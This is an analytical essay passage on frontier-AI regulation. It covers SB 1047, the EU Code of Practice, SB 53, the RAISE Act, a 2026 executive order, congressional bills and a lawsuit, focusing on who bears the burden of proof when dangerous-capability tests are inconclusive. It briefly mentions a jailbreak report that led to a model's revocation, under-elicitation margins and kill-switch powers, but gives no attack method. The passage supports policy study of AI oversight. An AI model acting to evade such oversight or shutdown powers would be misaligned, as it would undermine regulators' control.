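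### SB 1047 and proving a negative

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered only the largest models. Early drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. These included helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties and carrying out cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. To qualify for the exemption, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that others might make to the model after release.

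The developer made this judgement itself, before training if possible and otherwise after testing the finished model. It then had to certify its reasons to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The developer could use a shortcut for a model that would do no better on the relevant benchmarks than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had the exemption.

Opponents, who included investors and open-source developers, said the bill required developers to prove a negative. They argued that no developer could test every way of using a model, and that an honest mistake might look like perjury. They were right that testing cannot completely exclude a capability. Supporters replied that the bill's standard, "reasonably exclude", was lower than proof.

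The objection was also weaker than it sounded, because a developer without the exemption could still train and release its model. The developer had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down and follow a written safety protocol, but had to withhold the model only if an unreasonable risk remained. The early draft required safeguards when a model's safety was in doubt, much as Anthropic's policy did a year later. The objection was stronger for open-weight models, since their developers can't foresee every modification.

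Wiener amended the bill several times. One revision replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, and a later one removed the exemption. The final text required "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, and it barred the release of a model that posed such a risk. Reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence, which the plaintiff has to prove. For most violations, the state's attorney general could have sought penalties only once harm had occurred or was imminent. After an ambiguous test, the developer could have released its model, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the release was unreasonable.

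Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and training cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

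Signatories promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set measurable risk tiers beforehand, mostly by capability, and compare the model with them. The comparison must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers get around.

The size of the margin can determine whether a model passes. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. If Anthropic had added a 20 percent margin for weak elicitation, the ratio would have been about 3.0, over the limit. The Code sets no figure for the margin, so a developer could choose 10 percent instead, which would give about 2.78, just under the limit.

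A signatory that can't determine that the risk is acceptable must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, or reassess the risk before going further. An inconclusive result therefore counts against the developer in both training and release, which is stricter than any American law in force.

But the developer still decides for itself whether its case is good enough. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. It does not have to wait for an answer, so the model stays on the market even if the Commission never reads the report.

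If the Commission disagrees, it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can request further safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so the Commission has to produce evidence for that request. The Act's wording is looser for the harsher step of restricting or withdrawing a model, which the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in court.

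The Commission may find it easier to challenge a developer's assessment than to prove that the model is dangerous. It needs only the developer's own report to show that the developer ignored weak elicitation, but to prove danger it would have to resolve the question that the developer's tests left open.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind it, which is that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, report their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

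Under SB 53, companies don't need approval to release a model, and nobody can block a release because tests were inconclusive. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. A promise to halt whenever the company cannot rule out a capability therefore has some legal force, but the law imposes no such duty on companies that haven't made the promise. A company could also remove the promise before testing its next model, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

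SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that announces on thin evidence that it has "ruled out" a capability might therefore have to defend its grounds in court.

New York came closer to a prohibition in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and made the law largely follow SB 53. The enacted law gives nobody the power to stop a release on inconclusive evidence, and even under the original ban the state would have had to show that a risk was unreasonable.

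AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these two laws with one from Illinois because all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These audits check compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

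### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the government would have up to 30 days to assess each model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

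Taking part is voluntary. The administration finished the testing framework by early August but has kept it confidential (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders don't know what standard a model has to meet. Neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

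On paper, a developer that has waited 30 days can release its model whatever the tests found. But the government had already shown in June that it could intervene, when it used export control law to revoke public access to Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the revocation to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the export rules as a strained fit for such an action.

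About two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion about the order in June, although the two organisations seldom agree on regulation.

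When tests are inconclusive under this arrangement, a developer can't tell what evidence would satisfy the officials, who can object without explaining why, and the public can't tell whether a release means the model passed. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

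### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which Trahan revised in November, licensed private verifiers assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

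This is close to the earlier decision rule. With the same costs, a model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 percent. That is a sensible test if someone can estimate the chance. If one verifier puts it at 0.5 percent and another at 3 percent, the definition does not specify which estimate to use, so whether the model passes depends on which verifier the developer hired.

The same text covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", but leaves some doubt about whether help that rival models already offer counts as publicly available. The exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind, which suggests that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's, at least for information. Practical assistance, such as correcting a failed experiment step by step, may be treated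 differently.

A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored adequate recommendations. This gives verifiers a good reason to report their doubts. Developers may still prefer a more lenient verifier if they can choose.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model's release and relies on independent verifiers. Requiring approval does not by itself settle who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, an inconclusive result keeps it off the market, but if the regulator may refuse only when it finds a danger, the same result leads to approval.

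The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, partly because the regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

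*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) places the burden of proof differently in ordinary cases and emergencies. Maloy wants companies to be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs describes the emergency power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which officials would presumably have to establish. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, roughly the time between Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 and the publication of the draft. Until those measures applied, a company could probably go ahead with a model after an ambiguous test, because ambiguity is poor evidence of immediate danger.

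A bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would make this the permanent rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An inconclusive evaluation could hardly meet that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Six weeks later, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called for the government to have the power to halt any model too powerful to contain easily. That power sounds broader, but its reach would depend largely on who had to show that a model was too powerful.

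The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, might not have been covered, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

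### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

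In a civil case of this kind, the plaintiffs must prove their claims, normally by showing that they are more likely true than not. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. If the evidence is inconclusive, the companies win and development continues.

The leaders' statements help the plaintiffs, but not enough on their own. AP quotes Amodei as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. By the cost comparisons used earlier, a 25 percent chance of disaster would be far too high. The plaintiffs don't have to show that disaster is more likely than not, since a practice can be unfair because of the risk it creates. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, and a court would still need evidence connecting the danger to what these five companies are doing.

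The plaintiffs could ask for a temporary order while the case continues. California courts weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can partly make up for a weaker showing on the other. This is close to weighing a missed danger against a false alarm. Judges are still likely to hesitate, because halting five companies would be very expensive and the plaintiffs would have to describe the harm expected within months.

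### The answers compared

| Law, bill or case | Who must produce evidence | Standard | Who decides | In doubt, or if the authority does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early draft | Developer | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Developer, under penalty of perjury | Safeguards apply; release is barred only if an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Developer documents its precautions; the state proves a breach | Reasonable care | Developer, then a court | Release goes ahead |
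| EU Code and AI Act | Developer; the Commission if it objects | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Developer, then the Commission | Developer may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable; if the Commission is silent, the model stays on the market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer | Its own framework | Developer; a court can impose fines | Whatever the framework provides |
| June 2026 order | Developer, voluntarily | Unpublished | Developer on paper, officials in practice | Release after at most 30 days |
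| FRONTIER Act (July text for the standard) | Developer and licensed verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Verifier assesses; the government can block | Release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Developer, with independent verifiers | Conditions for approval | Federal regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer and government evaluators | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary can block | Release goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
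| November 2026 lawsuit | Plaintiffs | More likely than not | Court | Development continues |

Only the EU Code and the MONITOR Act make the developer wait in doubt, and under the Code it waits for its own verdict.

### Should a release need approval?

Part of the case for requiring approval is that the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it knows most about its model and profits from the release. Senator Schiff adds that companies can't restrain themselves for long, which he blames on "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups, including Public Citizen, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies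 allow.

The shutdown of Fable 5 is another argument for requiring approval before release. Officials who have no power to review a model beforehand may still intervene after customers have come to depend on it. A company that has to seek approval at least knows whom to persuade and can appeal a refusal. Prior approval matters most when a model's weights will be published, because no later order can recall them.

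Critics doubt that a regulator could carry out the required assessments. A rule against release without assessment "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models and would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks a government laboratory might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

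More staff would not resolve ambiguous results, though. From May 2025 until September 2026, Anthropic could not say whether its models had crossed its biology threshold. A regulator that required proof that the models were safe without safeguards would have kept all of them off the market for those 16 months, and one that required proof of danger would have approved them without biology filters. Approval makes sense here only if the regulator can attach conditions, such as filters, vetted access or a date for new tests. Regulators would then be requiring what the companies did voluntarily, and a company could not drop the safeguards on its own.

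Opponents also fear that governments would abuse the power. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool, and that voluntary testing by CAISI already gives officials time to prepare. The Fable case supports the first claim, because Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The case also undermines the second claim, because officials used that power without any approval law. Published criteria and an appeal to a court would make such abuse harder, but not impossible.

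Release approval also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, so the SAFE draft has evaluators test models before internal use.

In the United States, the Constitution may limit when a law can place the burden of proof on developers. If courts treat model weights as protected speech, a licensing law could resemble film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the film is unprotected. The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on content, and a rule about a model's ability to attack computers might qualify. Still, a law under which developers lose when the evidence is inconclusive would be harder to defend in American courts than in European ones.

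### When silence counts as consent

An approval law also has to specify what happens if the regulator does not respond. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts about the safety data but no proof of harm. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company later withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug cannot be sold without the agency's approval.

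If a law treats a regulator's silence as consent once a deadline passes, the burden falls on the regulator, even if the law says that the developer must show safety. An official with unresolved doubts has to object in time, or the application is approved. The deadline also rewards a developer for submitting an application late with little evidence, or for submitting several models at once. The usual defence is Kelsey's method of treating an inadequate application as incomplete, so a law of this kind should start the clock only when the application is complete and let the regulator stop it if the developer withholds access.

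If a developer cannot release a model without approval, an understaffed or timid agency can block it indefinitely by not responding. The agency gives no reason, and the developer has no decision to challenge. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting a deadline after which silence counts as a formal refusal that the developer can take to court.

When a review deadline passes, a law can allow release with safeguards instead of choosing between unrestricted release and a ban. Suppose that 48 models a year need approval, the regulator finishes only half the reviews in time, and each of the other 24 models has a 2.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If a missed deadline counts as approval, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one dangerous model is released without safeguards. Using the earlier losses (1,000 for a missed danger, 10 for withholding a safe model), the expected loss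 over the 24 models is 528 under automatic approval and about 235 under automatic refusal. It is about 77 if the models can be released with safeguards that add a loss of 1 per model and prevent 90 percent of the harm.

No single deadline suits every danger. OpenAI's further tests of Astra would barely have fitted within the June order's 30 days, but the laboratory trial with beginners took far longer. A 30-day limit would force a regulator to decide about biological dangers using only the evidence it had at the start.

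Amodei has proposed that Congress bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, regardless of test results. Nobody would have to prove anything during that time, which avoids arguments over ambiguous evidence. But unless someone had the power to extend the period, a developer could go ahead when it ended even if evaluators had learned nothing.

Drug regulators still treat silence as permission for one kind of decision, whether a company may begin testing a new drug on people. The company can start 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. The first trials are usually small, doctors watch the participants closely, and the agency can stop a trial that goes wrong. AI legislators could make a similar distinction by allowing a filtered service for vetted users unless the regulator objects, but requiring explicit approval before anyone publishes the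 weights.
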